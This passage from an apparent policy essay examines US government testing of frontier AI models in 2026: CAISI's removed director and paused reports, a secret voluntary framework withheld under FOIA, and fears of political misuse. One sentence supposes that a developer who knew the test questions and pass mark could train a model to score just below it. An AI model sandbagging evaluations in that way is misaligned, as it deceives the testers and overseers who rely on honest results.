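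The White House had already removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started in April. In May, without explanation, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the new testing agreements. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal linked the decision to worries that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

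That concern justifies keeping a working attack secret, but it is a weaker reason for withholding every report. The pause also drew criticism from within the president's party. In a letter of 30 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible, arguing that its research helps American developers and had warned the public about security flaws in Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

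The pause makes the public more dependent on companies to learn what CAISI finds. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That summary may be fair, but Anthropic was describing a favourable verdict on its own product while CAISI was under instructions not to publish reports.

Transformer also notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Fable and Mythos list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. This is some evidence that CAISI's tests were less productive, perhaps because it has less money and fewer staff. But its team can find serious flaws, as it did in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and the companies may have left out classified findings. Congress is considering several bills, including the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's current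 tasks into law and raise its funding to $20 million.

### The framework nobody outside can read

The administration finished its voluntary framework by the deadline at the start of August, then told companies it would not publish the document. Officials went through it with selected firms at the meeting on 4 August. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants. The companies whose models the government tests therefore know terms that the public and most researchers don't.

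Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that monitors abuses of government power, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued in early September. That month, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to release the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The government responded to the suit with 132 pages that revealed very little.

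On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found for a narrowed version of the request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists them from the government's index. One is a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The office withheld it under exemptions that cover classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and internal government deliberations, and the framework was still secret in early November. The exemption for deliberations seems an odd fit for a finished framework that officials had already discussed with companies.

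Outsiders therefore can't tell from the order and the leaks whether testers set their own terms. A voluntary framework could still be strict for companies that join. It might require them to supply the final version and a helpful-only model for a full 30 days, with engineers on call, or it might let each company choose what to send and when.

The few terms that have become public mostly protect the developers. The order subjects early access to confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure requirements. Axios reported that the framework requires secure storage for the models, limits on employees' access, and detailed logs of who uses them. Good security may make companies more willing to share sensitive versions. But a broad nondisclosure rule could prevent testers from reporting that a company gave them an early checkpoint or too little time.

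*The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article (Conner, 2026), lists other unanswered questions, including which models the framework covers and whether it bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question became pressing in September, when the White House asked companies to hold new models back from UK AISI. The leaked definition covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models, which testers often can't examine until everyone else can download them.

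The White House didn't answer Semafor's questions about why it was keeping the framework private. Its legal response relies partly on national security, and secrecy makes sense for the tests themselves. A developer that knew the exact questions and the pass mark could train a model to score just below it, and a hostile government could learn which attacks worry the US most. These reasons apply much less to the number of days testers get, or to a rule that they must receive the release version.

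A commentator at Semafor suspected that the secrecy hides very little, because the science of evaluating models is still immature. If so, testers may not yet have firm terms to impose. Publishing the general rules would then do the government little harm, although it might embarrass officials who had described the framework as complete.

### Security or politics?

The administration's stated purpose is to use advanced AI to strengthen American cybersecurity while keeping new models away from adversaries. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, says the order formalizes companies' existing practice of giving trusted defenders early access. It argues that officials can better protect infrastructure if they learn what a model can do before everyone else gets it. The argument is strong, and testers need early access for the same reason.

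Critics worry that officials could use the same power against a company they dislike. The administration had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and had been fighting the company since February, when it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticises the June controls because they followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold, which made it hard to tell whether officials wanted to reduce a danger or damage the company. Conner imagines worse cases, such as a president who blocks one company's model while allowing a model from a competitor his family has invested in.

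Conner's cases are hypothetical, and he accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The government also delayed the launch of OpenAI, with which it had no comparable feud, and it restored Anthropic's models in under three weeks. This fits a real, if hasty, concern about security better than a plan to ruin Anthropic. The feud may still have made officials act faster or more harshly. OpenAI received a request before its launch, whereas Anthropic received an order three days after its launch that took effect immediately. The Amazon report may explain the difference, because the government learned of it only once Fable 5 was on sale.

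Officials in the administration could also press the testers for a particular result. They have a reason to prefer an alarming one if they want to stop a launch, or a mild one if they want a favoured company's model on sale. CAISI's staff may have less to fear from an annoyed developer than they did in 2024, but more to fear from the White House, because the administration they work for has already replaced their director and stopped their reports.
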